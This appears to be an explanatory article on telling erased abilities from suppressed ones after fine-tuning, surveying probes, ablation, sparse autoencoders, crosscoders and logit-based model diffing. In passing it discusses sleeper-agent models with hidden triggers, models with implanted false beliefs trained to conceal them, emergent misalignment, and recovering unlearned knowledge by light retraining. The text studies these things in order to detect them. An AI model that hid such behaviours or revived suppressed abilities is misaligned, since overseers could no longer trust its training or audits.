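# Detecting what fine-tuning switches off in a language model

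## What fine-tuning changes, and four ways an ability can disappear

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on very large collections of text, a stage called pretraining that produces the base model. A base model continues text the way similar text usually continues, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question or an insult. Developers train it further to make it an assistant. Any further training of a trained model is called fine-tuning.

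In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, until those replies become more probable. Preference training works from comparisons: each prompt comes with a preferred reply and a rejected one. The older recipe, as Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fits a separate reward model to human preferences and then uses it to train the language model. That is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{ref}$, and minimises

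$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the preferred reply, $y_-$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the frozen copy, or when the rejected reply loses it. The formula contains only probabilities of replies. Nothing in it specifies how the network should bring the rejected reply down, and there are many ways to do that.

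Developers often fine-tune a model to stop it from doing something. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove specified knowledge, called the forget set, while using other material, called the retain set, to preserve the rest of what the model learned. If the training works, the unwanted output no longer appears, but its absence doesn't show what changed inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mostly modulates existing capabilities and seldom creates new ones. If fine-tuning also seldom erases capabilities, many abilities that seem forgotten may still be in the weights.

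### Looking inside

While a model processes a text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token position has a running list called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

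where the attention part mainly moves information between positions and the MLP part (a multilayer perceptron) mainly transforms it in place. Because the stream is a sum, one component can write a signal into it and a later component can write the opposite.

A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one concept. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These small networks approximate an activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Papers that use SAEs also call these features latents.

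Three tools recur in almost every study of lost abilities.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A high score shows that the property can be read from those activations, but not that later layers use it. A low score is weaker evidence that the property is missing than it may seem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two features share one dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each is 1 with small probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The best linear probe explains half the variance of $f_1$, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero errs only when both features are on, and it explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, about 99 percent at $p = 0.01$. Someone who used only the linear probe might have reported that the feature was badly degraded.

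Ablation means deleting a component or a direction while the model runs, to see what depended on it. If the output does not change, the component may still have contributed to it, because another pathway may produce the same output without it. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations, to see what it causes. For refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on comparable prompts that it answers. The difference is a direction that they can strengthen or weaken. Barez and colleagues point out that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the behavior, since the added direction may work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

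### Four states behind one silence

Suppose a model answers a question only when a score is above 0. The score is a knowledge signal minus an inhibitor, which is a component that suppresses something else when active. Before fine-tuning, the score is 4 − 0 = 4, so the model answers. One kind of training leaves the knowledge intact but adds an inhibitor of strength 6, which lowers the score to 4 − 6 = −2. Another kind erases the knowledge, which lowers the score to 0 − 0 = 0. Neither fine-tuned model answers. Removing the inhibitor returns the suppressed model's score to 4, but the erased model has no knowledge left to recover.

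An ability can disappear in two more ways. In the first, the knowledge signal still reaches 4, but later layers no longer read it, so its weight in the score is 0. The ability is active inside the model but disconnected. In the second, the machinery is intact but the prompt no longer triggers it, so the signal is 0 on this input but would be 4 if something did. Every case except erasure, which removes the machinery from the weights, is a form of suppression, in which the machinery remains but the ability no longer shows in behaviour.

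| State | Score | Probe for the knowledge signal | Ablation of the inhibitor | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0 − 0 = 0 | Finds nothing | No inhibitor; score stays 0 | About as slow as learning it new |
| Held down by an inhibitor | 4 − 6 = −2 | Finds it | Score returns to 4 | Fast; the inhibitor only has to weaken |
| Disconnected | (0 × 4) − 0 = 0 | Finds it | No inhibitor; score stays 0 | Fast; one connection has to return |
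| Not triggered | 0 − 0 = 0 on this input | Finds nothing on this input | No inhibitor; score stays 0 | Fast; the trigger has to return |

No single column is enough to tell all four states apart. The probe cannot distinguish an erased ability from an untriggered one, and further training cannot distinguish the three suppressed states from each other. Ablation identifies the inhibited state, but only if someone has already found the inhibitor. Deleting the knowledge signal itself also separates the inhibited model from the disconnected one, if one measures the score instead of the behaviour. The score drops from −2 to −6 when an inhibitor is present and does not change in the disconnected model.

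The training column also applies only if the training examples don't contain the missing answers, because such examples would teach the answers again. A relearning experiment, which briefly retrains an unlearned model to see how much returns, therefore has to test on items left out of the retraining.

### The states in trained networks

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network similar to the score example. It compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions on one axis. After ordinary training, they penalised any output for B while holding the compressing half of the network fixed. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an input containing B scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Suppression reduced AUROC to 0.505. They then restored only the bias,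 a single number that shifts B's score up or down before the network sets negative values to zero. This raised AUROC to 0.815 on average across 100 networks. The recovery was partial, since with the threshold set for about 1 percent false positives, the repaired output caught 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B.

They also tried a cruder repair, which took the absolute value of the suppressed score. This raised the output for B, but raised it most when only A was present, and detection fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. An experimenter who looked only at inputs containing B would have called this a recovery. A restored output is therefore evidence of recovery only if it also stays low when B is absent.

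When the compressing half could train as well, restoring the bias gave only 0.501, and a linear probe of the compressed state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Both are usual signs that B is gone, but a more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.722, until a little added noise lowered that to 0.502. What remained of B was faint and fragile, which fits neither a clean inhibitor nor a clean erasure. The network is tiny and its features are synthetic, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but the same ambiguity probably arises there.

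The main evidence for inhibitors in real language models comes from *Erase or Hide?* by Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025). They applied common unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with facts about celebrities as the forget set. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, which gives a local estimate of how far the neuron pushes that probability up or down. Real removal should shrink the upward pushes, but in most cases the downward pushes grew by more than the upward ones shrank. The training had made neurons suppress the answer while leaving much of the support for it in place. A gradient score is only an estimate, so it is weaker evidence than deleting the neurons and seeing the answer return. Still, the finding fits their retraining results, where fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy on the rest from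 0 to as much as 68 percent.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe disconnection under the name "suppression", meaning that intermediate layers still encode information that the output masks. They made an image classifier unlearn one class, then steered it towards that class's SAE features from the original model, at ten times the difference between the two models. Accuracy on the forgotten class recovered for most of the 12 unlearning methods they tried, often from 0 to above 80 percent. But it also recovered, to between 96 and 100 percent for the class "bird", in a model that they had retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without any birds. They conclude that features from pretraining survive such retraining, which may be right. However, the intervention imports the missing signal from another model at high strength, so a recovery shows only that the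 later layers can still turn the signal into the label, not that the unlearned model produces the signal by itself. The result would also look much the same if the class were merely untriggered.

The best-known case of an ability that the input no longer triggers is toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Lee and colleagues found MLP neurons that write toxic words into the residual stream. One set of each neuron's weights determines when it fires, and another determines what it writes. DPO training cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights. Lee and colleagues describe the capabilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed". The neurons fired less because small shifts spread over the layers had moved the residual stream away from the region that activates them.

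In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected this account without overturning it. They took four untuned models, including GPT-2 medium, and set the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons: those that write in the toxic direction became less active, and those that write against it became more active. Copying the shifts of all the contributing neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models and somewhat less in the other two. Because a single round of training lowered the activity of some neurons and raised that of others, the four states are better treated as changes that can occur together in one model than as categories for whole models.

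Erasure is the hardest state to illustrate, partly because researchers disagree about what counts. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", uses a model retrained without the data in question as its standard. Lower probabilities, overwritten answers, refusals and output filters all fail that standard, even when they completely stop the model from producing the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a range from suppressed behaviour through weakened representations to true forgetting, which must hold even against someone with full access to the weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a much looser definition, in which knowledge is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased otherwise. Two standard unlearning methods count as erasure under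 this definition, although the paper reports that light fine-tuning can relearn some of the knowledge. Researchers who agree on the facts can therefore describe the same model's knowledge as erased or suppressed, depending on the definition they use. The looser definition may be good enough for a company that serves a model only through a chat window, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

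### Switching off by adding

In the score example, the suppressed model loses an ability because training adds a component, the inhibitor, which goes from 0 to 6. Nothing else changes, so the knowledge signal is still 4.

This matters for model diffing, the comparison of two related models' internals, usually before and after fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues define it as a search for differences in either direction, but they motivate it by the need to monitor features that fine-tuning has "introduced or amplified". That emphasis is reasonable, because features that grow stronger have helped to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, and some tools, such as the crosscoder (an SAE trained on two models at once), can list features that seem to belong to only one model. Applied to the suppressed model, a search for new features would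 find the inhibitor. The search might correctly label the inhibitor as a feature that fires on questions about a certain topic, but the label would not show what the inhibitor suppresses. The knowledge signal would not be on the list, because it did not change. To find it, someone has to delete the inhibitor and see what comes back.

A search for features that went quiet would flag both the erased model and the untriggered one, because the signal drops from 4 to 0 in each, but it couldn't tell them apart. In the disconnected model, the signal is unchanged and there is no inhibitor, so searches for quiet features and for inhibitors could both find nothing at the layer that carries the knowledge. We therefore need evidence that can distinguish these cases in a real language model, where nobody knows the terms of the score in advance.

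## Instruments that compare a model before and after fine-tuning

Every term was visible in the score example, but a real model computes thousands of numbers at every token position. A researcher comparing it with its base model has to choose what to measure and which changes to look at first. Either choice can lead the researcher to miss something that fine-tuning switched off, and most of the instruments in use were developed to find what fine-tuning adds.

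### One dictionary for both models

The simplest comparison uses a single SAE, usually one trained on the base model, and leaves it fixed. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, converts each model's activations into features with that SAE, averages every feature over the texts, and subtracts:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\text{ft}} - \bar z_i^{\text{base}}$$

A negative value means that feature $i$ became quieter. Suppose the dictionary has three features:

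| Feature | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Signed change | Place in a list of increases | Place by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | −5 | Last | First |
| B | 0.2 | 2.2 | +2 | First | Second |
| C | 3 | 3.1 | +0.1 | Second | Third |

Feature A changed most, but it decreased, so in a dictionary of many thousands of features, a list of the hundred largest increases would start with B and leave out A. Reading the full ranking from both ends also shows the largest decreases and requires no extra computation.

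The omission matters because researchers often test only the features that rank highest. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier study of emergent misalignment worked. The researchers first picked the SAE features whose activations differed most between the two models. They then steered a model with each of these features, sampled many replies and had a language model grade them. It was impractical to do this for every feature, so features that missed the shortlist were never tested causally. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), the shortlist consisted of features that the fine-tuned model activated more strongly. OpenAI's researchers also found assistant-related features that had become less active, so the instrument can detect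 losses when people look for them.

The choice of SAE also matters, because an SAE learns a direction only if it helps reconstruct the activations used in training. If feature A had fallen to 0 everywhere, an SAE trained only on the fine-tuned model would not have learned it, and the table would have no row for A. An SAE trained on the base model may lack features that fine-tuning created, including a new inhibitor. A search for suppression therefore probably needs both SAEs.

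Dumas and colleagues tested both a chat-model SAE and a base-model SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that comes in a base and a chat version. The chat-model SAE yielded chat-specific features that they could interpret. When they used the base-model SAE to look for such features, they could not interpret the results. They suggest that the special tokens that mark turns in a chat may interfere, that the two models may differ too much, or that the SAE may have been too small or too briefly trained. They were looking for features that fine-tuning added, so their result doesn't show whether a base-model SAE can detect features that fine-tuning switched off. A large difference between the models would cause problems for that task too, though.

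A clear fall in an SAE feature's reading doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning weakened the concept. An SAE reads a feature roughly by measuring how far the activation extends along a fixed direction. If fine-tuning rotates the model's direction for a concept by 60 degrees, a reading of 6 drops to 3 even though the concept is as strong as before. A convincing label also doesn't establish what the feature represented. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Someone who finds that "the chemistry feature" became less active still has to show, by steering or ablation, that the base model used it for chemistry.

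### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from both models at once, which avoids the choice between a base-model SAE and a later one. For each text $x$ it reads the activations of both models at the same layer and computes one shared activation for each feature $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

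It then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own set of directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The original version minimises the loss that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write for two models $m$ as

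$$\sum_m \|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first part of the training loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, increases for every active feature in proportion to the lengths of its two directions, one in each model. Adding these lengths separately encourages features that have a long direction in one model and none in the other.

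Those lengths supply the comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative decoder norm

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

and call a feature base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. If feature A keeps its direction and falls from 6 to 1 on every text, the two lengths have a ratio of 6 to 1 and the norm is 0.083, so A counts as base-only. Feature B comes out at 0.955 and counts as chat-only. But a feature that falls from 6 to 3 scores 0.25, which belongs to none of the three bands. An ability that fine-tuning halves could easily go unexamined for that reason.

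Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They compared crosscoders that use the L1 penalty with ones that use BatchTopK, which instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of texts.

| Band | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
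| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

In the BatchTopK version, 11,216 features fall outside all three bands, although some of these may never fire.

Minder and colleagues studied the chat-only set because it should contain the features that emerged during chat training. They list this choice as a limitation because it left the base-only and shared features "relatively unexplored", and they expect those groups to hold important differences too. The base-only counts, 1,437 and 5, are more relevant to what fine-tuning switches off, but they are hard to interpret without understanding why they differ so much.

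### Two ways to manufacture a missing feature

Minder and colleagues identified two artefacts of the L1 penalty that can make a feature falsely appear to exist only in the chat model. The penalty treats the base and chat models alike, so both artefacts can also make a feature falsely appear to have been lost in fine-tuning.

Complete Shrinkage happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose the shared activation is 1 on a single text, and let $s$ be the concept's strength in one model and $n$ the length the crosscoder gives its direction in that model. The crosscoder minimises $(s-n)^2 + \lambda n$, so the best length is $n = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of strength 2 in the base model gets a length of 1.5. If fine-tuning has weakened the concept to 0.4, its length in the chat model is 0. The relative norm is then exactly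 0, the same as for a perfect base-only feature, so a researcher would report the concept as missing from the chat model even though it is still there at a fifth of its former strength.

Latent Decoupling splits one concept into two features. Suppose a concept activates at strength $\alpha$ in both models. The crosscoder can use one shared feature, or a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty:

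$$\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \alpha\left(0 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The training loss is no lower for the accurate description. Each such split makes it look as though fine-tuning added one thing and removed another when it changed nothing.

In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction). In 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts. Such a pair may reflect a real change, in which both models represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts. That would be the untriggered state, with the base-only feature marking where the concept used to fire and the chat-only feature showing that the chat model can still represent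 it. However, the 109 pairs include fewer than 8 percent of the 1,437 base-only features.

BatchTopK reduces both artefacts. It has no penalty on length to push weak directions to zero, and it limits the number of active features, so splitting a shared feature in two uses two places instead of one. But this limit also favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. The dictionary can therefore leave out a feature that fine-tuning removed. Because the training objective can distort the counts, five base-only features may be too few, and 1,437 is probably too many.

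The cut-offs also treat the two sides unequally. Activations are larger in the chat model, which shifts the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat side. A feature with length 1 in the base model and 0.19 in the chat model scores 0.095 and counts as base-only. If chat training makes all activations a fifth larger, the same feature scores 0.114 and no longer counts as base-only. This probably explains part of the gap between 5 and 134, though we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

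### Latent Scaling, and its mirror image

To find out which chat-only features were real, Minder and colleagues stopped relying on the lengths and went back to the activations. Latent Scaling asks how much of a feature's chat direction the base model's activations contain at the moments when the feature fires. It finds the best multiplier for each model $m$:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{m}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

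The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally.

Two further ratios help tell the two artefacts apart. The error ratio $\nu_j^{\varepsilon}$ replaces the activations with what remains after subtracting the contributions of all other features. A high value points to Complete Shrinkage, because the base model contains the concept but the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct it. The reconstruction ratio $\nu_j^{r}$ uses the crosscoder's reconstructions as the target, and a high value points to Latent Decoupling, because other features already represent the concept. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as genuine if $\nu_j^{\varepsilon} < 0.2$ and $\nu_j^{r} < 0.5$.

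Of the 3,176 chat-only L1 features, 2,132 failed with a ratio above 0.6, compared with 1 of the 134 from BatchTopK. Across five pairs of models, between 49.5 and 98.3 percent of the L1 features that seemed to belong only to the fine-tuned model failed in this way. The pairs included a model fine-tuned on medical text and one trained on reasoning by reinforcement learning.

A causal test by Minder and colleagues supported this finding. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output remained from that of the real chat model. They compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. Over nine tokens near the start of the reply, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm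 did not predict how much of the gap the features closed.

They state the test for chat-only features. The mirrored version that follows is an extension of their method and not one of their results. It exchanges the two models and asks how much of a base-only feature's direction the chat model's activations still contain:

$$\gamma_j^{m} = \underset{\gamma}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\gamma f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{base}} - h^{m}(x_i)\right\|^2 \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\gamma_j^{\text{chat}}}{\gamma_j^{\text{base}}}$$

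A ratio near 0 supports a real loss at that layer, and a ratio near 1 means that the crosscoder reported a loss that did not happen. The error and reconstruction versions carry over as well. For the error version, the target for each model is

$$y^{m}(x_i) = h^{m}(x_i) - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_i)\, d_k^{m} - b^{m}$$

and for the reconstruction version it is $\hat h^{m}(x_i)$. If the chat model's leftover activation still contains the direction, the penalty shrank a weakened feature to nothing. If its reconstruction contains the direction, other features have taken the concept over. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 should not carry over untested, since the chat model's larger activations inflate $\rho_j$. A sample of shared features would show what value to expect when nothing is lost.

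The mirrored test can't distinguish a weaker concept from a rarer one, because its multiplier $\rho_j$ is an average. This matters more for losses than for gains. Suppose a base-only feature fires with activation 1 on ten texts, and the base model contains its direction at strength 6 on each. If fine-tuning halves the concept's strength on every text, the chat model contains the direction at strength 3 on all ten and $\rho_j$ is 0.5. If fine-tuning narrows what triggers the concept, the chat model may contain the direction at strength 6 on five texts and 0 on the other five, and $\rho_j is again 0.5$. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual texts. Even $\rho_j = 0$ shows only that the old direction is absent from these activations. The chat model may still be able to produce it on other texts, or may now represent the concept with a different direction.

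### Why the two sides come out equal

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful, and found two patterns that complicate any count of base-only features. First, features exclusive to either model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Second, the two models had nearly identical numbers of exclusive features, and those that the team could interpret were similar in both models and fired in similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behaviour.

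They explain the first pattern by competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. To get a place, an exclusive feature has to reduce the error more, which it does by combining several concepts and firing more often. Synthetic data supported this: exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 places in the dictionary, but not when there were 450 true features and 4,096 places. Large language models probably have far more features than any dictionary has places. This suggests that a narrow ability lost in fine-tuning, such as knowledge of one family of compounds, would rarely get its own base-only feature. It might instead be part of a feature that also fires on several other things.

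The equal numbers of exclusive features are harder to explain. On synthetic data the crosscoder recovered the true proportions, so the method does not force symmetry. Minder and colleagues count 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features in an open replication on Gemma 2 2B, and their own L1 crosscoder has about 2.2 chat-only features for every base-only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the symmetry comes from their models or training data. Removing chat transcripts from the data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20 percent but left the symmetry in place.

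Their more promising idea is that fine-tuning adjusts features without adding or deleting them. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar one that also responds to the request itself. The two no longer fire together reliably, so the crosscoder lists one as base-only and the other as chat-only. When the team generated synthetic features that fired together only some of the time, the crosscoder treated them as exclusive to one model or the other, in equal numbers. If this is right, many base-only features are earlier versions of features the fine-tuned model still has, and counting them is a poor way to measure how much it lost. Researchers can check for this by searching the chat-only list for a feature that fires in related contexts before calling a base-only feature a loss.

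They also partly relieved the crowding by forcing about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models and applying only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. These designated shared features captured much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive features fired less often and became easier to interpret, although they stayed symmetric.

Losses can also occur among features classed as shared. The relative norm compares only a feature's length in each model, so a feature can count as shared even if its direction differs between them. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61 percent of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions, and the rest had moved further apart. Most of these shifts may be harmless. But if the later layers still read the old direction, a concept could stay strong and no longer affect them, and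 it would not appear in any list of base-only features.

### Variants that give differences more room

Several later designs try to make changes easier to find. None is meant mainly to detect what fine-tuning switches off, and some would do this better than others.

In stage-wise fine-tuning, the researcher trains an SAE on the base model and then continues training it on the fine-tuned model, so each feature keeps its index and its direction can be tracked. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this to sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They introduced the new model and the new data in separate stages, in both orders, and looked for features that rotated in the last stage of both sequences. In one experiment, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of these stages. A language model flagged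 12 percent of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when the researchers kept the ordinary model and changed only the data, it flagged 17 percent, so rotation alone is not good evidence that the model changed. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend steering to confirm its findings.

The method has a more basic problem with lost features, because cosine similarity compares only direction and does not show whether a feature has become stronger or weaker. Feature A drops from 6 to 1 along the same direction and still scores a perfect 1. A feature that stops firing may look especially stable, because it no longer contributes to the reconstruction and further training is therefore unlikely to move its direction much. Comparing how often each feature fires before and after fine-tuning would catch this, and the data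 for that comparison are already available.

Dumas and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training an SAE directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. This "diff-SAE" uses its whole dictionary to represent what changed. In the causal test described above, with base activations passed through the chat model's later layers, the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap in output. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent, and so did the part of the difference it had failed to reconstruct. A smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 features still closed 82 percent. These results suggest that the diff-SAE captures the changes that matter for behaviour better than the crosscoder does, at least in this one small model.

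A diff-SAE can detect a loss, but it can't distinguish a weakened signal from an opposed one. If a concept's signal weakens from 6 to 1 along direction $d$, the difference is $-5d$. SAE activations can't be negative, so the dictionary represents the fall as a feature that points along $-d$ and has activation 5. The same feature would appear if the original signal were still at 6 and a new inhibitor were writing −5 into the residual stream, because the activations contain only the sum. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to look at what individual components write, as Yang and colleagues did with the neurons in their unlearned Llama model.

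Dedicated Feature Crosscoders reserve places in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into features for model A only ($I_A$), for model B only ($I_B$) and for both ($I_S$), and minimise

$$\Big\|h^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j d_j^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j d_j^B\Big\|^2$$

plus a term that revives unused features. A feature in $I_A$ plays no part in reconstructing model B, so nothing pulls it towards becoming shared. They built this for models with different designs, such as Llama and Qwen, but if A is the base model, $I_A$ guarantees places for things that fine-tuning removed. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, it recovered more of the exclusive ones than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small. The price was generally more false positives, which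 Jiralerspong and Bricken consider acceptable in safety audits because a missed feature costs more than a false alarm.

The trade is probably worthwhile for detecting losses too, because BatchTopK leaves so few base-only features. But the researcher chooses the size of $I_A$ before training. Training pushes the crosscoder to fill those places even if fine-tuning removed nothing, so a feature's presence there is not evidence of a loss unless an independent test confirms it. Jiralerspong and Bricken offer one such test. They learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer the feature, steer both models with the feature and have a language model rate how similar the results are. If a base-only feature still produces its behaviour in the fine-tuned model, the later layers can still use it, though the caveat about imported signals that applies to Jang and colleagues'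 image classifier applies here too.

The Delta-Crosscoder puts the difference itself into the loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 20 percent of the features for shared structure and require the others, $z_\Delta$, to predict the change between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

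$W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the fine-tuned and base models' directions for those features. Part of the training text consists of the two models' replies to general prompts, which brings out small differences. In tests on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, some with implanted false facts and others with emergent misalignment, the method found features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features found them in six.

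The formula treats gains and losses alike because squaring removes the sign, but the selection of features does not, because Kassem and colleagues examine only the three at the right-hand end of the relative norm distribution. Their written definition puts the base model's length in the numerator, so that end should hold features specific to the base model. Yet adding the features they found there produces the new behaviour, as expected of gains, so it is unclear which end they mean. In the misaligned models they also found a feature that causes refusal when strengthened and compliance with harmful requests when weakened. A model trained on harmful advice could plausibly lose some of its tendency to refuse, but steering the feature in both directions can't show which way training moved it.

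In their control experiment, which compared two identical copies of a Llama model, the relative norms of all the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506. That range gives an idea of how far the method's values deviate from 0.5, in either direction, when the models do not differ.

### Comparing outputs

A researcher can also skip the internals and compare what the models predict. Before a model converts its scores for the next token into probabilities, each token $v$ has a score called a logit. The difference after a text $x$ is

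$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

Logit-difference amplification exaggerates this change while the model writes, by sampling from $\ell_{\text{FT}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{FT}} - \ell_{\text{B}})$ with $\alpha > 0$. This makes rare new behaviours more frequent and easier to spot, but it makes lost behaviours rarer and harder to spot. If a token's logit falls from 5 to 2 in fine-tuning, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ pushes it down to −1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ brings it back to 5, but only because the formula then reduces to the base model's logits, so the token's return gives no evidence about what remains in the fine-tuned model.

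*Diff Mining* compares the logits of the original and fine-tuned models on existing text, so neither model has to generate any. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 general texts. At each position, they take the 100 tokens whose logits increased most after fine-tuning, then count how often each token appears across all positions. They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

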